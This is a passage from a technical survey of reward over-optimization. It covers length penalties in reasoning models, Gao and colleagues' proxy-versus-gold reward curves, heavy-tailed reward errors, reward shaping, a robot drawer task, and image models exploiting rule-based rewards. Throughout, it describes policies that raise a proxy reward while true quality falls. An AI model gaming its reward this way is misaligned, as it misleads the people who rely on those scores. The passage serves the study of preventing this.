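The first row shows that hitting the limit and failing to answer were nearly the same event. The second row is weaker evidence because reward rose and cutoffs fell during training, and any two quantities that trend in opposite directions will correlate negatively. If the explanation is right, the exact-match reward should have a weaker correlation, but for one seed the correlation is −0.50, as strong as those of the other rewards. Jayadas and colleagues call the evidence correlational and note that the model's earlier training may already have favored brief searches. The obvious test would be to raise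 the limit and repeat the runs.

Shorter attempts were not more accurate in themselves. In seven of the nine runs, checkpoints that searched more scored higher on the test questions.

### When brevity stops going with correctness

The cap also affects how to interpret a finding about explicit length penalties. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty of varying weight to a correctness reward and tracked the correlation between length and correctness among responses to the same problem. The correlation was negative at first, meaning shorter responses were more often correct, and moved towards zero as training continued. Heavier penalties shortened responses faster but also lowered accuracy faster, and gave a worse trade-off between length and accuracy.

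They take a negative correlation as a sign that the model is overthinking and that training can safely remove some of its reasoning. As the redundant steps disappear, the same penalty starts to remove useful ones.

Part of the early correlation may instead come from the 8,192-token cap on responses during training. The untrained Qwen3 models averaged more than 12,000 tokens on the AIME competitions, so many early responses to hard problems must have been cut off, making them both long and wrong. As responses shrink, these cases disappear and the correlation weakens, even if the model has lost no useful reasoning. But accuracy also fell on separate test problems, so the penalties must have done some real damage.

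Their alternative gives extra reinforcement to the shortest correct response in each group, with no length term in the reward. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with average length in tokens in brackets. All the trained models used GRPO.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.9% (9,250) | 68.4% (8,809) | 55.6% (7,624) |
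| Correctness only | 70.6% (5,998) | 69.5% (5,689) | 60.6% (7,384) |
| Penalty with preset bounds | 67.6% (4,311) | 66.3% (4,712) | 61.6% (5,585) |
| Penalty relative to the group | 64.4% (3,967) | 60.3% (2,993) | 60.6% (5,792) |
| Shortest correct response reinforced | 71.7% (5,133) | 71.3% (4,716) | 61.7% (6,448) |

The penalties reduced the accuracy of both Qwen3 models but not of the DeepSeek model. On Qwen3-4B, the penalty with preset bounds and the method that reinforces short correct responses reached almost exactly the same average length, yet their accuracy differed by five points. The loss therefore depends on which responses training shortens, not only on how short they become, and a penalty shortens failed attempts as readily as successful ones.

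### What the length-only reward predicted

Singhal and colleagues' experiment showed early that length is among the easiest things for an optimizer to change. Its runs without a KL penalty also showed that rewarding length does not protect the content. The newlines in *Chart-RVR* are a cruder version of the same problem.

The length-only reward was a poor guide to length penalties in reasoning models, partly because it had a stopping point. Once an answer reaches L tokens, the reward pushes it back toward L if it grows or shrinks. A penalty relative to the group's average has no stopping point, because half the responses are always longer than the median, however short they all become. The results for the two Qwen3 models fit this difference, since the relative penalty gave shorter responses and lower accuracy than the penalty with preset bounds.

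The length-only reward also had no competing objective. Changing the length of answers to conversational questions carried little risk because the base model could write a passable answer at almost any length. In mathematics, a length penalty may remove steps the model needs to reach the answer, and accuracy falls mostly on problems the model was already likely to get wrong. An experiment with an explicit length term also could not isolate the effect of an output cap. Qwen3-8B shortened its responses by 35% when it was trained only for correctness under a limit of 8,192 tokens.

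## A reward model standing in for human judgment

Singhal and colleagues had no gold reward to show whether longer answers were better or merely scored better. Human judgments could provide one, but tracking quality over a whole training run requires many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized answers against the smaller models, and measured how the large model's score changed.

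### Between a rule and a person

The large model, with six billion parameters, came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and supplied the gold reward. It scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher score always counted as better. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters. They rescaled the gold reward so that the policy's answers had a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before optimization.

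As with file size, the experimenter can compute the true, or "gold", reward of any output exactly. This has an advantage over human preferences, because the proxy's error on any text is the difference between its score and the gold score. But the gold reward is a neural network, so nobody knows which text would score highest. The experimenter can therefore tell whether the gold score rose or fell during a run, but not what fraction of the possible gain the run achieved.

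Gao and colleagues optimized the proxies with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, and the KL divergence of its output distribution from the base model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

### The over-optimization curves

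Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the results, with different values for each method and proxy. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. This β is not the weight on the KL penalty.

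Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, so the main evidence for them is how well they predict new data. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

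d = α / (2β), where R = α² / (4β)

(A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β · log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp( α/β − 1 ), where R = β · exp( α/β − 1 )

The best-of-n score falls back to its starting level at twice the distance at which it peaks, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning score does so at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

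The paper plots its coefficients without listing their values, so the example below uses illustrative round numbers: α = 0.6 and β = 0.15 for best-of-n, and α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 for reinforcement learning.

| KL from base | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.60 (peak) | 0.46 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 55 | 7.4 | not feasible | 0.74 (peak) |
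| 403 | 20 | not feasible | 0 |

With these numbers, best-of-n peaks at about 150 samples and has lost its whole gain by about 24 million. Reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence to reach its peak, but the peak is higher. Gao and colleagues observed both differences. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimized, because a policy can change in many ways unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

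### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Because β appears inside an exponential in the formula for the peak, a small reduction in β has a large effect. In the example, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.08 moves the peak from a KL of 55 to 245 and raises the gold score at the peak from 0.74 to 1.25.

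More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size.

A six-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not seem to exploit the proxy sooner. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

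At a given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. This equivalence is exact for idealized reward weighting, but Gao and colleagues observed it here in only one setup and warn that it may be sensitive to the training settings.

### The gap that a simple rule cannot reproduce

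The proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d, after the gold score had begun to fall. An experiment with a single explicit rule can't produce this widening gap, because the trained reward and the true reward are the same number. The outputs can still get worse by a standard the rule leaves out. For example, a model rewarded for large JPEG files can stop producing recognizable animals, and no amount of extra data would correct that. A proxy, however, estimates the gold reward, and the size of its error depends on its training.

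Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, that both follow bell curves, and that both average zero. Among answers with proxy score c, the average gold score is then

c · Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

If the two variances are equal, half of any increase in the proxy score is real. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

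Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. This proxy still ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-n does no harm however large n is. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then rise, depending on the conditions.

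### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine whether a KL penalty can protect a model from errors in its reward. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the error. The answer depends on how likely very large errors are, and specifically on whether X is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) as x grows, for every positive t.

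Their first theorem applies when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model. However high a reward one asks for, and however small a KL divergence one allows, some policy achieves both. The construction is simple:

1. Choose a high threshold t, and let T(t) be the base model's probability of producing an output with a reward above t.
2. Raise this probability to c/t, where c is the desired increase in average reward, and leave the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged.
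3. These outputs each have a reward above t and make up a share c/t of the total, so the average reward rises by about c or more.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log( 1/T(t) ). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

Suppose T(t) = 1/t³, c = 10 and t = 1,000,000. The new policy then produces an extreme output once in 100,000 answers. Its average reward is at least 10 higher, but its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.0003. With a light tail such as T(t) = e^(−t), the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10.

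If the true value V is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base model is barely more useful than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, in which the proxy reward is arbitrarily high but the true value has barely improved, catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and whether training finds one depends on the optimizer.

The result is much better if V and X are light-tailed and independent. The exponential factor in the target distribution then splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), where β is the penalty weight. Training favors high V regardless of the error X, and if V has no upper limit, its average grows without bound as β approaches zero.

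The error must be independent of V here, and it isn't enough for the proxy to be right on average. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V follows a standard bell curve. The error follows a wider bell curve centered on zero when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore correct on average at every level of quality. But the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average of V back to zero.

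To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. Scores for random token strings looked light-tailed for the smaller model and were ambiguous for Starling.

Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token sequences with very high Starling scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The same divergence would be enough to pick the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

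If the proxy's errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, Gao and colleagues' gold scores should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues infer that the errors depend on quality, meaning that the outputs a proxy overrates most tend to be bad. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Explicit rules usually avoid the heavy-tailed case because their rewards are bounded. A keyword reward never exceeds 1, and a picture of fixed resolution has a maximum file size. A learned reward usually has no built-in limit.

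### Changing the scale of the reward

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common open reward models look light-tailed, so they created heavy tails artificially. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on the scores of a small proxy, raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. At the 8th power, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a score of 2 becomes 256. The ranking of answers doesn't change, but a few extreme scores dominate training.

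With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. A penalty based on Rényi divergence largely prevented the collapse. For an order a greater than 1, this divergence is

( 1/(a − 1) ) · log Σ π(y) · ( π(y)/base(y) )^(a − 1)

Rényi divergence raises probability ratios to a power, so it heavily penalizes multiplying the probability of even a few outputs by a large factor. At order 2, the best policy's probabilities grow in proportion to how far the reward exceeds a threshold, whereas under a KL penalty they grow exponentially with the reward. However, the experiment used the same penalty weight throughout, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

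Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, changed the scale in the opposite direction. Reward shaping means transforming the reward model's score before training on it. Their method, preference as reward (PAR), uses

shaped reward = σ( r − r_ref )

where r is the score of the policy's answer, r_ref is the score of an answer from the model before reinforcement learning, and σ is the logistic function. The result is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that the new answer is better. It rises fastest when the two answers score about the same, as they do early in training, and levels off near 1.

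The formula for the target distribution shows how much this can matter. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and have shaped rewards of 0.99 and 0.999. At the penalty weight that Fu and colleagues used, 0.005, the target makes the second about 6 times as probable as the first. With the original scores, which differ by 2.3, it would be about 10^200 times as probable. PAR gives clearly good answers almost equal rewards, much as a keyword reward gives the same reward to every text that contains the word.

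Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared PAR with seven other remedies. The table shows how often the language model DeepSeek-V3 preferred each trained model's answers to the starting model's, adjusted for length.

| Method | Change to the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | None | 0.1% |
| Clip | Limits scores to one standard deviation from the running average | 0.0% |
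| Meanstd | Subtracts the running average and divides by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Reg | Adds a regularization term when training the reward model | 0.0% |
| *ODIN* | Uses a quality score trained to be unrelated to length | 0.0% |
| LSC | Uses the logarithm of a logistic function | 47.6% |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Minmax | Rescales scores by their running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
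| PAR | Uses the logistic function | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running average, so they rise with the scores. A fixed ceiling reduced the damage in a separate test. *ODIN*'s answers were still four times as long as the starting model's.

The table exaggerates the differences because it compares the models at the end of training. Fu and colleagues found that PAR hardly improved the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was to keep the model good for longer, so choosing when to stop training mattered less.

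In further tests, standard PPO collapsed completely with Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while PAR remained stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward. PAR helped less under GRPO, which lacks PPO's reward-predicting network. This supports the team's explanation that very large rewards destabilize that network, and suggests that part of the damage came from the optimizer rather than from errors in the reward.

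Limiting the reward has a drawback when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. If its reward has a ceiling, it has no incentive to account for the rare, huge gains and losses that matter most.

### Newer models and other remedies

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a simple rule for the amount of data, which the original results lacked. The best of N draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s lies about s · √(2 · log N) above the average. M comparisons provide direct information about at most 2M answers, so in their model the gain from optimizing a proxy can grow no faster than √(log M). The gain also can't exceed s · √(2K), where K is the KL divergence allowed. They conclude that K should grow in proportion to log M.

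They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, though log M did almost as well at 99.0%. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The good fit does not confirm the mechanism, because the theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent, but a real reward model generalizes from one answer to similar ones. They also tested only selecting or reweighting answers, and left policy training and human preferences to future work.

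The gold score has also risen and then fallen under a newer kind of reward, which gives a policy credit for meeting written criteria. In a medical test in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Gao and colleagues' curve also predicts the benefit of collecting new preferences during training. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage and the same coefficients throughout. Each stage then gains (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)), and the total is

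R = d · ( α − β · log d + β · log k )

In the earlier example, dividing the run up to the peak into three stages adds 0.81 to a score of 0.74. Using six stages would add another 0.51. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model and found that over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice.

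Some remedies keep the same proxy but change how the policy is trained against it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, which periodically replace the base model in the KL penalty with the current policy. In theory, k rounds with penalty weight β have the same target as a single round with weight β/k. The two methods reached similar proxy scores, but the resets gave a significantly higher gold score. Since the target was the same, the difference must come from the path the policy took during training.

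Other methods make the optimization less greedy or the reward model's scores more conservative. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces best-of-n with a random choice that favors higher-scoring answers, so an answer is less likely to be picked because the proxy overrated it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the proxy so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar answers. Policies trained on the fine-tuned proxy did better without KL regularization, whereas those trained on the ordinary proxy did better with it.

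### Shared blind spots

The main objection to these experiments is that the gold reward is a model too. Gao and colleagues used the same architecture for the gold model and its proxies, and they acknowledge that real reward models may be correlated in ways that limit how far the results transfer. If a proxy and the gold model make the same mistake, exploiting it raises both scores, and the experiment records an improvement where a person would see damage. The curves may therefore understate over-optimization.

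The problem appears in one of the paper's examples, a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness in a road and had a gold score of 0.55, so by the gold reward, the additional optimization had improved the answer.

The gold score can fall even when the proxy and gold models don't share an architecture. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the main trends using proxies from the open Pythia family and a gold model from a separate project, AlpacaFarm. However, the effect was clearly visible with best-of-n only when 25% of the preference labels were reversed. Aouad and colleagues also used different model families, Llama for the gold model and Qwen for the proxies, but they fitted the height of the peak, not the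 decline after it.

Reward models from different sources can share mistakes. According to *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models reduces the exploitation of errors but does not eliminate it, because the models share systematic errors.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tests the objection most directly. Its gold model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to predict which of two stories received more votes on Reddit, and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The gold model supplied the labels for proxies that either gave a verdict immediately or reasoned first. All the models belonged to the Qwen3 family. The proxies that reasoned agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but the policies they trained had lower peak gold scores in seven of eight comparisons.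 In another test, a proxy with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of it with 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples therefore does not reliably predict how a proxy will behave under optimization.

The gold model gave its verdicts without reasoning, so it may have favored policies trained with proxies that did the same. Raychev and colleagues checked 80 pairs of stories with a different judge, which preferred the story from the policy trained with an immediate-verdict proxy in 42. That is too close to half to confirm the original result, and the second judge was another Qwen3 model.

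The gold score also did not reflect a severe loss of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-scoring checkpoint began with the same line. A judge that compares one pair of stories at a time cannot detect this, even if its preferences match human ones perfectly.

Human checks of the automated judge remain small. Two members of Fu's team compared 200 pairs of answers from PAR runs. One preferred the trained policy's answers 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. This supports the judge's overall win rate for PAR, but the sample didn't include the collapsed runs.

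### A simulator as the truth

In a robot simulator, the gold reward can be an ordinary program instead of a neural network. The simulator records the position of every object, so the program can tell exactly whether a task succeeded, much as it could measure file size. The reward used for training can still be a learned model that sees only camera images. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to test reward models that score a robot's attempt to follow an instruction.

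In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its policy was a diffusion model that generated movements instead of pictures, and the team trained it with PPO over the denoising steps, as in DDPO. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
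|---|---|---|
| Robometer (learned) | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B (learned) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A single gold curve would not have revealed the problem, because success rose under every reward. The usual test of the reward model would also have missed it. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognize. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

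The target distribution explains why both outcomes became more common. When β, the penalty weight, is large, exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, so the share of any type of outcome in the target is approximately

(share under the base model) · [ 1 + (its average reward − overall average reward) / β ]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its reward is above average, even if another outcome scores higher. Street scenes became more likely at β = 1 in the red-pixel example for the same reason. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so training made successes and wrong-drawer failures more common and low-scoring failures less common.

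Applying this rule requires only the untrained policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring another cube. The policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube directly replaced stacking the right one, and the rule compared the scores of these two outcomes. It predicted that training would go wrong in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training on Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The rule was correct for all nine sets of training runs, and the team made seven of the nine predictions in advance.

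Stronger optimization can bring back the familiar decline. In a simpler version of the drawer task, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, GRPO training concentrated the policy on the highest-scoring sequences. Wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and the success rate fell.

The remedy in the last row of the table removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and re-renders the images, which Robometer then scores. The effect carried over to a physical robot, with 120 trials for each reward. Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.8% for the re-rendered reward, 10.0% for task completion and 8.3% before training.

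The evidence covers two simulated tasks, and only the drawer task was repeated on hardware. The method also requires someone to define the wrong outcome beforehand, so the rule can predict whether a known type of failure will spread, but not which unanticipated failures a policy will develop.

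## Rule-based and preference rewards compared in image models

Barceló and colleagues trained one face generator on both file size and a learned aesthetic score, but the runs were hard to compare because they had not gone equally far. More recent experiments train general-purpose image models on both kinds of reward with the same optimizer. Their rules, such as whether a picture contains four giraffes or whether a sign is spelled correctly, are also closer to what users want than file size is.

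### Adding randomness to a flow model

In a flow-matching model, only the initial noise is random. GRPO needs randomness at every step, because it works by making some steps more probable than others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore add noise at each step and adjust the velocity so that the overall distribution of pictures stays the same. As in DDPO, the sampler then draws each new picture from a bell curve of fixed width s around a predicted mean μ. The KL divergence of one step from the base model has a simple form:

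KL = ‖μ − μ_base‖² / (2s²)

The mean depends on the model only through its velocity, so this is proportional to the squared difference between the two models' velocities. Fan and colleagues penalized the same difference but weighted the stages differently.

The method generates its training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40. These images look worse, but GRPO relies only on how the images in a group compare. The change made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

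*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DDPO, Flow-GRPO, DRaFT and several other methods all move the model towards a version of the base model tilted by the reward. They differ mainly in how they estimate the direction and how strongly they apply it at each stage. The faster methods the team designed from this result did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting what the reward omits or gets wrong.

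### Three rewards, with and without a penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) on three rewards. The composition reward uses GenEval, a benchmark of prompts that specify objects, their number, colors and positions. For counting prompts it is

r = 1 − | number of objects − number requested | / number requested

so three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. For color and position prompts, a picture earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right color or position. The text reward is 1 minus the number of character corrections the rendered text needs, divided by the length of the requested text, with a minimum of 0. The third reward is PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between pictures made from the same prompt.

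The penalty weight β was 0.04 for the two rule-based rewards and 0.01 for PickScore. The table gives the score on the task used for training, with the base model's score in brackets, then five scores on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. Higher is better for every score. DeQA rates images for visible flaws such as distortion and damaged texture, while ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward predict human preferences.

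| Reward in training | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| Composition, no penalty | 0.95 (0.63) | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| Composition, KL penalty | 0.95 (0.63) | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 (0.59) | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
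| Text, KL penalty | 0.92 (0.59) | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 (21.72) | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, KL penalty | 23.31 (21.72) | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

Without a penalty, both rule-based rewards lowered every measure of quality, the composition reward far more than the text reward. Training on PickScore raised every measure. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because PickScore overlaps with the measures, which is plausible for the preference models but less so for DeQA, which measures technical flaws and also rose slightly.

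With PickScore as the reward and no penalty, the pictures lost variety instead of quality. They converged on one style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical results. The paper shows this only through sample pictures and does not measure variety numerically for any of the three rewards. It therefore shows clearly that the rule-based rewards reduced quality, but not that they preserved variety.

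The results for composition fit the analysis of keyword rewards. Pictures that meet all the conditions earn the same reward, however ugly they are, and among them the KL penalty favors those the base model is more likely to produce. If the reward were pass or fail, β = 0.04 would multiply the odds of a correct picture by exp(25), or about 70 billion. Even on a prompt that the base model gets right once in a million attempts, the target distribution would be correct more than 99.99% of the time, and its correct pictures would look just like the base model's. The penalty should therefore protect quality with almost no loss of accuracy, as it did in the composition results.

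### Rules that depend on detectors

With these two rewards, the experimenter knows what a perfect picture should contain but not which flawed pictures will also score well. The rule for counting giraffes is explicit, but it relies on a neural network to find the giraffes, and the other reward relies on another network to read the signs. In Black and colleagues' experiments, LLaVA scored pictures with a written number as if they showed the right number of turtles.

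Much of the improvement in composition was nevertheless real. After training on 60 types of object, SD3.5-M's score on 20 other types rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on prompts for two to four objects, its accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. The detectors used for the training reward also scored these tests, but results on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relationships, help confirm the improvement. The model's score for spatial arrangement on that benchmark rose from 0.29 to 0.54.

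Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, tested a wider range of rewards. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SD3.5-M with PPO, using a copy of the image model to predict the final reward from an unfinished picture. With preference rewards, the model settled into recurring styles, colors and layouts. Checkable rewards usually led to more severe exploitation, which could begin very early in training. When the model was trained on composition alone, its pictures often had the right objects but a bare or missing background, and some repeated the same structures.

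A missing background could have two causes. The rule doesn't score backgrounds, so the model can stop drawing them without losing reward. The detector may also find objects more reliably on a plain background, in which case removing the scenery would increase the average reward. The second cause is possible only if the detector makes errors, so measuring its accuracy on plain and cluttered pictures would help tell the two apart.

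Training on composition and a preference reward together gave richer scenes and delayed the exploitation, but did not prevent it in long runs. SD3.5-M reached a composition accuracy of 0.98 when trained on composition alone, but only 0.92 when also trained on a preference reward and a text–image matching score.

### Whether the penalty prevents damage or delays it

Liang and colleagues found that the KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but that exploitation looked much the same with and without it once runs had reached comparable rewards. Liu and colleagues are much more optimistic about the penalty. They report that runs with a suitable penalty need more training but reach the same reward with image quality intact, and that using the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early.

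Both comparisons are at roughly equal reward, but neither is conclusive. Liang and colleagues describe their result in a few sentences, without scores or sample pictures for the penalized runs. Liu and colleagues give the scores, and the final rewards are close. But a composition score of 0.95 is near the maximum, so training can keep changing the model long after the reward has stopped rising. If the unpenalized run reached 0.95 early, some of the damage may have come later, and stopping the run when it first reached that score would have made the comparison fairer.

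In principle, the penalized target has the smallest KL divergence from the base model for its level of reward. If an unpenalized model earns the same reward with worse pictures, it has probably changed in ways the reward did not require. The benefit of a penalty at equal reward therefore depends on how much unnecessary change the optimizer makes without one. It also depends on the starting model, because a penalty that keeps a model close to a weaker starting point preserves less quality. Liang and colleagues trained without classifier-free guidance, and their SD3.5-M scored only 0.20 on composition before this training, compared with 0.63 in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

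*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements for preference rewards. It compares GRPO with a KL penalty, GRPO without one, and the paper's own method, DRIFT, at matched levels of reward. The table gives the Vendi score, which is the effective number of different pictures. HPSv2 is another model trained on human preferences.

| | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, HPSv2 | SD3.5-M, PickScore | SD3.5-M, HPSv2 |
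|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.0 | 79.0 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 36.9 | 40.8 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.7 | 44.1 | 39.1 | 35.7 |
| DRIFT | 44.9 | 45.9 | 44.0 | 39.0 |

The penalty prevented between 5% and 16% of the loss of variety under GRPO. This is close to Liang and colleagues' account, and it suggests that *Flow-GRPO* overstates the penalty's effect when it claims that the penalty prevents the collapse under PickScore. For the composition reward, the *Flow-GRPO* scores remain the better evidence, and they favor the penalty.

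### Falling variety at constant entropy

A common way to keep a language model's outputs varied is to reward the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* that the corresponding measure is useless for flow models, because it stayed constant during Flow-GRPO training while the images became more and more alike.

The reason is that each denoising step draws from a bell curve whose width comes from a fixed schedule. For a picture made of d numbers, the entropy of one step is

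(d/2) · log( 2πe · s² )

Training changes the mean of the bell curve, which doesn't appear in this formula.

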